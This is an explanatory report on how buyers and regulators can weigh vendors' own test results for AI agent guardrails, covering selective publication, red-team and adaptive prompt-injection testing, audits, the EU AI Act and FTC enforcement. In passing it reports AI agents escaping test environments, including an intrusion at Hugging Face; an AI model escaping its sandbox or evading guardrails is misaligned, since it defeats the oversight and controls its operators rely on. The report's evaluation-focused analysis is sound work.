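This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a buyer thinks a guardrail has a 30% chance of being good, meaning it stops nearly all the attacks the buyer cares about. Otherwise it is weak. A good guardrail passes the vendor's scripted suite 95% of the time, and a weak one passes it 30% of the time.

| Published result | Chance if good | Chance if weak | Likelihood ratio | Buyer's new estimate that it is good |
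|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass in one run, committed to in advance | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 58% |
| A pass in any of five independent versions of the suite | Almost 100% | 83% | 1.2 | 34% |
| A pass in an independent adaptive test | 70% | 5% | 14 | 86% |

For the committed run, the ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Multiplying the initial odds of 0.43 by this ratio gives odds of about 1.36, which is a chance of 1.36/2.36, or 58%.

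Now suppose the vendor may try five versions of the suite and publish any pass. A weak guardrail will pass at least one version 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5), so a published pass raises the buyer's estimate only from 30% to 34%. This is true even though each version was a genuine test and the log of the published run could be signed, accurate and complete.

Five attempts are rarely independent, however, because versions that share templates tend to pass or fail together. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied the same problem for developers who privately test several variants of a model and submit the best. In their illustrative scenarios, 27 related variants counted as between 5 and 19 independent ones. If the vendor's five versions counted as only two independent ones, the buyer's estimate would be 46%.

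Outsiders usually can't find out how many attempts a vendor made, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts there could be before a published lead loses its statistical support. One lead on a public leaderboard lost that support if the developer had tested three or more variants, while another kept it under every adjustment they reported. In the worked example, a single extra independent attempt brings the buyer's estimate below 50%.

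The adaptive test has a much higher ratio mainly because weak guardrails seldom pass it. A vendor that ran the same test under the same commitment would deserve the same ratio, but an independent tester gives the buyer more reason to believe that the attackers really tried and that nobody left out a failure.

The ratio depends most on how often weak guardrails pass. If a weak guardrail passed the scripted suite 60% of the time instead of 30%, a committed pass would lift the buyer's estimate to only 40%. Raising the good guardrail's pass rate from 95% to 100% instead would hardly change the estimate (59%). Vendors can show that their suite is hard by running it on a known weak guardrail, as AgentTrust's developer did with a list of 50 common patterns.

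### Five points of control

A vendor can influence a result by choosing the cases, tuning the guardrail on them, running the tests, scoring the outcomes and deciding what to publish. Each of these mostly helps a weak guardrail, since a good one would probably pass anyway.

A vendor that chooses the cases may avoid hard attacks without meaning to. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design their tests to confirm that a product is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible, and that internal teams look for the failures they can imagine from their own position. Developers had originally reported near-zero attack success for most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, which suggests that weak defences often pass the tests their developers choose.

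Tuning on the test cases can inflate a score more subtly. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines systems whose developers try many prompts or settings on a benchmark and keep the best. The winner's score can overstate how well the system will do on new cases, because part of its lead comes from luck on the old ones. The paper recommends freezing the list of candidates and then evaluating them on separate cases. In its experiments, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped at all.

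Even the opportunity to tune a model to a test can make its score hard to interpret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train the model on the benchmark. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether OpenAI kept the agreement.

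A vendor that tests its own product also chooses which version to test. In 2025, Meta submitted an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard. That version was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the one Meta released. A guardrail vendor could similarly test a strict configuration and ship a relaxed one.

Depending on how a test is scored, a guardrail can get credit for refusals made by the model behind it. Either component can refuse a request, but a typical results table gives only the total. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted refusals from systems in which a guardrail screens requests before they reach a model. When the guardrail read what the attacker had sent, it produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the harmful request arrived through a channel the guardrail doesn't read, the model produced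 all of them.

The guardrail's share rose to 99% when the test software showed it the plain request behind a disguised attack, which a deployed guardrail would not see. The researchers traced this error to the design of widely used test code, so even a careful vendor could make it. Vendors can count the guardrail's blocks separately from the model's refusals at no cost, and buyers can ask for both numbers.

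### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective publication in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many variants privately and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it launched Llama 4. According to the conference version of the paper, one of the 27 then appeared on the public leaderboard in second place.

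Singh and colleagues also submitted their own models to measure how much a provider could gain by publishing only its higher score. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In each case the provider would have gained several places, and with the identical copies the gain would have been due entirely to chance.

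LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' scores lie within the margin of error. LMArena estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The advantage then fades because new users keep voting on the published model. LMArena also defends private testing as a way for developers to find their best model, and says any provider may use it. Willison was disappointed that the site's first public reply did not address the unpublished scores, which he considered the most interesting point in the study.

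Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The study is strong evidence that companies tested privately and published selected results, but weak evidence of how much they gained by it, because its experiment used only two pairs of models. It also concerns users' preferences, not safety.

Selective publication could do more harm in a vendor's demonstration than on LMArena's leaderboard. New votes on the leaderboard gradually correct a lucky score, and LMArena has promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough votes arrive. A vendor's published test results get no such correction unless someone tests the product again.

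### Sponsored drug trials

Researchers have studied the effect of sponsorship in medicine for much longer than in AI. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined the results of papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The usual checks for poor methods did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment.

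A buyer can't use the 1.27 directly as a discount. If sponsorship made favourable results 1.27 times as likely for good and weak products alike, the likelihood ratio would stay the same. But a good guardrail that already passes 95% of the time can't pass 1.27 times as often. In the worked example, multiplying the weak guardrail's 30% by 1.27 and raising the good one's rate to 100% would reduce the buyer's estimate after a committed pass from 58% to 53%. This discount is much smaller than the one for choosing among five independent attempts.

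The review also can't show that sponsorship caused the difference. Companies may fund trials of drugs that really are better, or compare them with poor alternatives. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three others. Overall, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

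Most of this effect came from selective publication. Sponsors were more likely to publish trials in which their drug did well, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. The trials were similar in length, dosage and types of patient, although they may have differed in ways Oostrom could not observe. This supports the worked example's emphasis on hidden attempts, because a buyer who checks only how well a vendor ran its published test could miss the main source of bias.

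Drug trials are an imperfect comparison for guardrail tests. They are expensive, and regulators and journals scrutinise them. A software vendor can run a suite of attacks in minutes and discard the result without anyone knowing, so selective publication could be a bigger problem with guardrails. But a buyer can often repeat a guardrail test cheaply, while few doctors could repeat a drug trial.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

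Hiring an outside tester does not remove the conflict of interest if the vendor chooses and pays the tester. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this can be. Highly polluting factories there had to submit an environmental audit each year, and each factory hired its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it, with four changes:

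- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Factories under the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the researchers estimated that a proper one cost around 40,000 for a typical textile factory. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements. They reported that only 7% of particulate air pollution readings were over the legal limit, while the independent checks found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

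The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also reduced their pollution.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for a report of compliance, if we assume that the independent checks were correct and that auditors never wrongly reported a violation. On those assumptions, auditors under the old system passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit, which gives a ratio of only 1.5. Under the new system they passed about 14%, which gives a ratio of about 7.

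Because the researchers assigned factories at random, this is strong evidence that the rules for choosing, paying and checking auditors affected what they reported. It does not show which of the four changes mattered most. The auditors' reports became more accurate when the bonuses began, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Red-teaming differs in an important way, because an honest red-teamer may still lack the skill to find a weakness, whereas an honest auditor with a working instrument can measure pollution.

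### The case for vendor testing

A vendor would be negligent to leave all the testing to outsiders, because it has the source code, knows about earlier failures and can run attacks before every release. Cochrane's finding about better-controlled trials also suggests that a company's money and experience can improve its tests.

Outside evaluators may know too little about the product. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that third-party evaluations of AI models often give much lower scores than developers do. Some of the gap may come from developers' unusual prompting methods, and some may come from outsiders failing to get the best out of a model. In guardrail tests, a lack of skill instead makes the product look better, so a buyer should check an outside team's record as well as who paid it.

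Outside testers also have interests. A firm that sells red-teaming may benefit from alarming results, and one that depends on a vendor for repeat business may benefit from reassuring ones. Even a specialist such as Irregular can misconfigure a test.

These are good reasons for vendors to keep testing, but buyers still need to discount the results. A vendor's knowledge of its product improves its private tests, but buyers can judge only the part of that work the vendor chose to publish.

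Outside testing is also more practical for public models than for agent guardrails. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources that evaluated AI models after their release, and 211 came entirely from third parties. Anyone can send questions to a public model, but testing a guardrail inside a company's agent usually requires the vendor's or a customer's cooperation. Developers don't always promise to cooperate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework because the developer offers to "work with" outside testers only when it considers this warranted, and makes no commitment to let them replicate its evaluations.

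### When a vendor reports its own failure

Dai and colleagues named their Hearsay benchmark after the courtroom principle that what a party says about its own conduct is not proof of it. Courts commonly more readily believe a statement that damages the person who made it, because people seldom invent facts that harm them. A vendor's results therefore deserve little discount when they damage the vendor.

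In the worked example, a good guardrail fails the committed run 5% of the time and a weak one 70% of the time, so a reported failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.07. That lowers the buyer's estimate of the probability that the guardrail is good from 30% to 3%. The vendor's control over the test makes the failure stronger evidence, because the guardrail failed on cases the vendor chose, and the vendor had an incentive to publish a pass instead.

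*The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His statement is more persuasive than the same accusation from a competitor. But he had left Meta by then, so he had less to lose by saying it than the company would have had.

A vendor's admission of a failure is good evidence that the failure happened, but not that it was the only one. The vendor might disclose a minor weakness to appear candid, an old version's faults to sell the new one, or an incident only because someone else was about to reveal it. Any explanation that comes with the admission should still be discounted where it favours the vendor. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, is strong evidence that its agents escaped, but weaker evidence for its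 claim that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident.

Researchers can also make their other findings more credible by reporting their failed predictions. *0%, 45%, or 99%* reports in its summary that its experiment refuted a registered prediction about which part of one defence caused that defence's inflated score. This shows that the researchers were willing to publish an unwelcome result, but not that they published all of them.

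### Practices that reduce the discount

A vendor can reduce the discount by giving up some of its control, or by letting others check how it used that control.

Registering a plan in advance limits the vendor's freedom to choose among results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks whether the testers published a timestamped plan, including their criteria for selecting and excluding tasks, before building the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried.

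Drug research offers some evidence that registration reduces the sponsorship effect. Oostrom found that the effect was smaller after leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Other rules and attitudes were changing at the same time, so registration may not be the only cause.

Making a plan available may achieve little if nobody compares it with the results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 90% of industry-sponsored trials with a full protocol available and in 84% of those without one. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that availability alone made results less favourable to sponsors.

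In the worked example, registration can at best raise the ratio from 1.2 back to 3.2. It can't make an easy suite harder, and even a sealed test plan may contain only attacks that the vendor already knows its guardrail will block.

A full record of runs can be stronger evidence than a single perfect score. Suppose the vendor runs five independent versions of the suite and reports that the guardrail passed four. A good guardrail would produce this result about 20% of the time and a weak one about 3% of the time. That ratio of 7.2 raises the buyer's estimate that the guardrail is good to 75%, compared with 58% after a single committed pass. If the guardrail had passed only one of the five, the full record would make it almost certain that the guardrail was weak, but a vendor that published only the pass could still make it look good. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that leaderboards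 keep a permanent public score for every variant a company submits.

Published test cases let buyers judge whether the attacks are relevant and difficult. Buyers can't do this when the cases are secret, as in *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark of enterprise AI systems. Its authors all work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems. They disclose this conflict of interest, state who paid for the study and leave their company's results out of the paper. They also acknowledge that a private set of test cases is "unfalsifiable by the reader". But vendors can tune their products to public cases, so each new run needs fresh cases that are published only afterwards.

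An outsider can check a vendor's report by rerunning only some of the cases. If a vendor had misreported ten of 48 cases, an outsider who reran ten chosen at random would have a 93% chance of finding at least one false result. As in Gujarat, the vendor must not know in advance which cases the outsider will check. The 93% figure holds only if the guardrail gives the same answer each time and the outsider tests the same version.

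Rerunning the vendor's tests can't reveal failures that the vendor left out, so outsiders also need their own test cases. If the guardrail in the worked example passed its committed run and then an equally difficult, independent suite chosen by an outsider, the buyer's estimate would rise from 58% to 81%.

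## What buyers and regulators can require

Buyers have the most influence over a vendor before they sign a contract, so that is the best time to ask for evidence. Regulators can demand evidence that no single customer could obtain, but in the EU and the United States the vendor still produces most of it.

### Seven requests

Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to have vendors state each claim in a form that can be audited, and say who writes each record and whether the buyer can obtain it. For claims about an evaluation, they advise asking for separate results from each data source, compared with a trivial baseline. The table adds requests about attacks, harmless work, proofs and updates.

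| Request | What a good answer changes | What no answer means |
|---|---|---|
| The claim in auditable form | The buyer can later show that the claim was false | The claim is a slogan that no record can contradict |
| The writer of each record, and the buyer's right to obtain it | The buyer can compare the vendor's log with an independent one | The log can show only that nobody has altered it |
| Results for each kind of attack, with a no-guardrail control and a trivial baseline | The buyer can find out where the guardrail adds protection | The total may come from easy attacks or from the model's own refusals |
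| False positives on the buyer's own work | The buyer can estimate the cost in interrupted tasks | The guardrail may score well by blocking too much |
| Adaptive testing by someone the buyer picks | A pass deserves much more weight than a scripted one | The score shows only that the guardrail handles familiar attacks |
| The assumptions behind any proof | The buyer has a list of conditions to check | "Verified" could refer to a minor property |
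| Retesting after changes | The results keep up with the product | The results may expire at the next update |

A trivial baseline is a method that takes no skill, such as flagging everything. Zhao and colleagues show its value with their benchmark, CatchBench. It scores tools that look for agents with more privileges than their tasks need. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it. The table compares a set of five rules with a program that flags every agent.

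| Source of the test cases | Flag everything | Five rules |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| InjecAgent | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic cases | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All sources | 0.601 | 0.654 |

On two of the six sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. The baseline's own score varies because it depends only on the share *p* of agents that really have too many privileges:

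F1 of flagging everything = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

A score of 0.154 therefore means that about 8% of the n8n cases were real problems, and 0.763 means that about 62% of the synthetic cases were. Even the score of 0.961 is weak evidence about the rules. On the same source, a method that looked only at the order in which each agent's tools were listed scored 1.000, so the result reflects how the test was built.

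A buyer can measure false positives safely by running the guardrail in a mode that records its decisions without acting on them. Suppose an agent makes 5,000 tool calls a day and the guardrail sends 1% of the harmless ones to human reviewers, who would then get about 50 false alarms a day. If one call in 10,000 is an attack and the guardrail catches every attack, the reviewers would see one every two days, or one for every 100 false alarms. A reviewer who has just approved 100 harmless calls may well approve the attack too.

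Buyers can limit the cost of retesting by having the vendor rerun its scripted suite after every update. The contract can reserve a new adaptive test for larger changes, such as a different model, a new tool or wider permissions, and require the vendor to announce those changes in advance.

### Matching the evidence to the harm

How much testing a buyer should demand depends on what a weak guardrail could cost. Suppose a company is considering the guardrail from the earlier worked example, which has a 30% chance of being good. The pass rates are again 95% (good) and 30% (weak) for the scripted suite, and 70% and 5% for the independent adaptive test. The agent would earn the company $100,000 a year with a good guardrail and lose it money with a weak one. If the company deploys the agent only after a pass, its expected yearly result is:

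0.3 × (good guardrail's pass rate) × $100,000 − 0.7 × (weak guardrail's pass rate) × loss

| Loss with a weak guardrail | Deploy without a test | Deploy after a scripted pass | Deploy after an adaptive pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $23,000 | $26,400 | $20,650 |
| $100,000 | −$40,000 | $7,500 | $17,500 |
| $1 million | −$670,000 | −$181,500 | −$14,000 |

When little is at stake, the scripted test is the best choice, because the adaptive test rejects too many good guardrails. This assumes that the vendor committed to a single run in advance. When the possible loss is $100,000, the adaptive test is better, and the company could pay up to $10,000 more for it than for the scripted one.

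If the possible loss is $1 million, neither pass justifies deployment. The company would do better to limit the damage, for example by having its payment provider cap the agent's refunds. If the cap reduced the possible loss to $100,000, an adaptive pass would again justify deployment. Some harms, such as a leak of medical records, cannot be capped once the agent has access, so the buyer should consider withholding that access.

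### A worksheet for one vendor

Gatewell is an invented vendor that advertises "100% of attacks blocked, tamper-proof logs". A travel company is considering Gatewell's guardrail for an agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. The company runs a one-month trial and fills in a worksheet.

| Item | What Gatewell first offered | What the company learned by asking |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about attacks | "100% of attacks blocked" | Rewritten: with version 3.2 and the company's settings, no attack in the agreed tests causes a refund that breaks refund policy 4 |
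| Results by kind | 120 of 120 blocked | 70 database attacks, 40 injections with well-known phrases and 10 emails seeking refunds |
| Same attacks, no guardrail | Nothing | 78 of the 120 succeeded, including only 2 of the 10 refund emails |
| Trivial baseline | Nothing | A public list of 50 patterns blocked 109 of the 120 |
| False positives | 0.5% of Gatewell's test calls | 46 of 2,000 calls from the company's own work (2.3%) |
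| Adaptive test | Nothing | A red team that the company picked caused a forbidden refund in 3 of 20 scenarios, with up to 200 attempts in each |
| Proof | "Rule engine proved correct" | The proof assumes that every refund passes through the gateway |
| Claim about logs | "Tamper-proof logs" | Rewritten: the log contains every refund the agent issued in November, and anyone can detect a later change |
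| Writers of the records | A signed log | The harness writes the log, and only Gatewell holds the latest hash |
| Independent record | Nothing | The payment provider's ledger shows 412 refunds from the agent's account in November, and the log shows 409 |
| Changes | "Continuous updates" | Gatewell will announce changes to the model, tools and rules, and rerun the tests |

The red team's three successes contradict the rewritten claim about attacks. Gatewell's original score was accurate, but only two of the 120 test cases were refund emails that would have worked without the guardrail, which is far too few to support a claim about refunds.

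The three missing refunds contradict the claim about logs if only the agent can use that account. If staff can use it too, the verdict is "undecidable" until another record shows who issued the refunds. The refunds may also have bypassed the gateway, which would mean the proof's assumption was false. No evidence could support "tamper-proof", but Gatewell could support "tamper-evident" by sending the company the latest hash every day.

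The company might still buy the guardrail to filter known attacks, at a price that reflects how close a free list of patterns came to the same score, but it would have no reason to raise the agent's refund limit. Zhao and colleagues' version of the worksheet includes a line for questions that no record can settle, such as whether the person who approved an action understood it.

### Cost and confidentiality

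A small company can't hire a red team for every product it considers. Several buyers in the same industry can split the cost of one test, or a vendor can pass on a report from a red team that another customer chose. Trials on the buyer's own work mostly require staff time, and some checks cost almost nothing. CatchBench, for example, runs on an ordinary computer in about a second.

Vendors also have good reasons to keep some details secret. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that evaluation results can help attackers as well as users. But secrecy is a poor reason to publish only a total, because a tester can sign a confidentiality agreement, keep the wording of the attacks private, and report only the types of attack, the budget and the results.

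The buyer's records need protection too, because an independent log of an agent's emails may contain personal data. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on who can read them and for how long.

### Who produces the evidence for a regulator

| Regime | Who produces the evidence | Who may check it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | The provider, meaning the company that develops the system | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office if the provider also built the model |
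| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | The provider and a "notified body", an approved outside assessor that the provider usually chooses | The same authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The provider, and the European Commission through its own evaluations | The Commission |
| US advertising law | The advertiser, before it makes the claim | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and a court if the FTC sues |
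| NIST's draft guidance | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | Nobody, unless a contract says otherwise |
| Common Criteria | The vendor and a laboratory that it pays | A national certification body |

### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. An agent that screens job applicants would normally qualify, while one that books gym classes would not.

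Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Zhao and colleagues note that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them, so a log that the harness keeps about itself might be enough to comply. More detailed European and international logging standards were close to completion in September 2026.

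Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A log of approvals does not show that they can do either. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its behaviour. It sets no maximum attack success rate, so providers have considerable freedom to decide what to test.

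These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws. An Annex III system that is on the market before the deadline has to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

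For most Annex III uses, providers assess themselves. Under the rules as they stood before the 2026 amendment, given in the European Commission's *Article 43*, only biometric systems may need a notified body, and only if the provider has not fully applied recognised standards. All other listed uses follow a procedure called internal control. Under this procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation. A provider could therefore use a scripted suite as part of its evidence, and no outsider would have to review it before the product went on sale.

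The Act requires a provider to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, so the largest changes legally require retesting. The Commission can also tighten the rules by extending outside assessment to other Annex III uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough assessors. A shortage is likely at first. In May 2026 Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, warned that authorities might not begin approving assessors for AI in medical devices until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to approve the assessors and have them assess the products.

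The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole supervision of systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office therefore supervises a recruitment agent that OpenAI sells and runs on its own model, while national authorities supervise a similar agent that a start-up builds on OpenAI's model. The AI Office can inspect a provider remotely or on site, and Orrick reports that the office can recover its costs from the provider when it finds a breach. The provider then pays for the investigation but doesn't choose the investigator, which avoids the conflict of interest that made Gujarat's auditors unreliable.

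General-purpose models have separate rules. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after their agents had broken out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers those tests, so an investigation could settle how far the Act applies to work inside a developer's own laboratory.

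### The FTC and the Evolv case

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but vendors there need evidence for what they advertise. The FTC (1984) explains in a policy statement on advertising that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a company uses a phrase like "tests prove" in an advertisement, it must have at least the level of support it advertises. Evidence gathered later may influence whether the FTC brings a case, but it does not undo the original violation.

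The rule also covers what an advertisement implies. A vendor that had blocked 48 prepared attacks could safely say so. If it advertised "100% of attacks blocked", many readers would reasonably take this to mean attacks in general, and the vendor would need evidence for that too. Whether a vendor has a reasonable basis for a claim depends partly on the consequences if the claim is false and the cost of getting evidence, so a vendor should expect to need more evidence for a guardrail that protects payments than for one that protects a restaurant guide.

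The FTC's 2024 case against Evolv Technologies shows how it applies the rule to a security product. Evolv sells scanners that use AI to detect weapons, and more than 800 US schools had them. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. Like Evolv's customers, a guardrail's buyers need to know the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting.

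The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes a second charge, which concerned testing. Evolv had promoted a report by a university centre for safety at sports events as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

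A fuller version of the report later became public by mistake. NBC Chicago reported that in this version the scanners detected most guns but only 58% of knives. A school worried about knives would have learned more from that figure than from any overall score. The allegations are also a reason for buyers to ask who designed an outside test and who edited the report, as well as who ran the test.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, which appears with the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), took effect on 5 December 2024. It bars Evolv from making claims about its products' performance, or about any testing, without competent and reliable evidence. The order defines this as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally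 accepts as accurate.

The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had piloted the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they could judge them for themselves. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv insisted that its technology works and said it had always encouraged customers to test independently.

The FTC is still bringing cases of this kind. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an AI-powered marketing service (FTC, 2026). But the FTC usually acts after customers have bought the product, and the Evolv settlement came two years after the knife incident. A buyer therefore can't rely on the FTC to have checked a vendor's claims.

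### Draft guidance from NIST, the IETF and OWASP

NIST had launched an initiative on standards for AI agents by April 2026, according to a NIST presentation (2026). Two of its drafts from that summer are relevant to guardrail claims. Both are voluntary, and their comment periods closed in September and October.

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026) covers agents as well as models. It gives organisations a method for designing their own evaluations instead of a fixed set of tests. They state their objectives, choose what to measure, carry out the tests and interpret the results. This suits a buyer whose agent faces unusual risks, but a vendor that followed all four stages could still choose objectives that its product easily meets.

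The other draft, AI 300-1, is the documentation guidance by Amironesei and Dunietz. It covers datasets and models but not whole systems, and it specifically excludes guardrail classifiers that check a model's output, so a vendor could complete every required field without describing its guardrail. Amironesei and Dunietz say there is too little established practice to standardise. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, disagrees. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports the group's argument that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact, and that research frameworks for documenting whole systems already exist.

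Another draft, on automated benchmarks, is more relevant to scripted test suites. NIST acknowledges in its announcement that these benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, but considers them useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on rules for agents' identities and permissions. The September 2026 draft, which Zhao and colleagues examined, requires tamper-evident audit records with seven minimum fields, including the action that the agent requested. The fields do not include the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient, so a log could meet the minimum without showing whether an email went to the intended person. OWASP's 2026 list of risks for agents recommends recording those details.

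The IETF draft is stricter about approvals. Under it, a click in the agent's own chat window does not authorise an action unless it is tied to a permission from a separate authorisation server. Zhao and colleagues go further and suggest tying each approval to the exact details of the action. They also suggest letting a person approve a limited batch of actions at once, since constant requests may lead people to approve without reading. None of these drafts creates a legal duty, but a buyer can copy the useful parts into a contract.

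### What a certificate covers

Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards, shows how narrow a valid certificate can be. Each certificate applies to a particular version of a product in a particular configuration, both described in a document called the security target. This document also states the threats the product should resist and the assumptions about its surroundings. The vendor usually writes the security target, then chooses and pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate the product against it. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

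Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002. The evaluation used published requirements for systems with non-hostile users and only accidental or casual security threats. Companies that connected Windows 2000 to the internet faced attackers those requirements did not cover. The certificate was genuine, but it did not establish what most customers wanted to know. A certified guardrail could have the same problem if its security target listed only known attacks or assumed that every action passed through its gateway.

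Common Criteria also offers a partial remedy. Governments and groups of users can write a protection profile, which is a set of requirements for a whole class of products, and insist that vendors meet it. The US scheme now accepts only products that conform to a profile it has approved. A group of banks could write a profile for guardrails on agents that make payments, and specify the knowledge, access and budget that attackers are assumed to have. Vendors would still pay for the evaluation, but they would no longer decide what it had to cover.

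### Certification schemes for agents

Most existing schemes let the company being assessed choose its assessor. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. To certify a company, an auditor checks, for example, whether it has a process for assessing risks. The certificate can show that a vendor takes testing seriously, but the auditor does not attack the vendor's guardrail, and the vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

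AIUC-1, a standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, applies to agents themselves and combines an audit with repeated technical tests. The company seeking the certificate pays for it, but the scheme's founders also arrange insurance for agents, which could improve the incentives. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes loses money if the tests are too easy. A buyer should check whether the insurer carries that risk, what the policy excludes, and whether the tests include adaptive attacks on the version the buyer will use.

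A less demanding proposal is the Auditability Card, a short form that Zhao and colleagues recommend publishing alongside a claim. Its six questions cover topics such as which actions the operator records and what happens when logs are missing. The operator fills it in, so it is a vendor's statement like any other, but an auditor can use it to identify which records to ask for.

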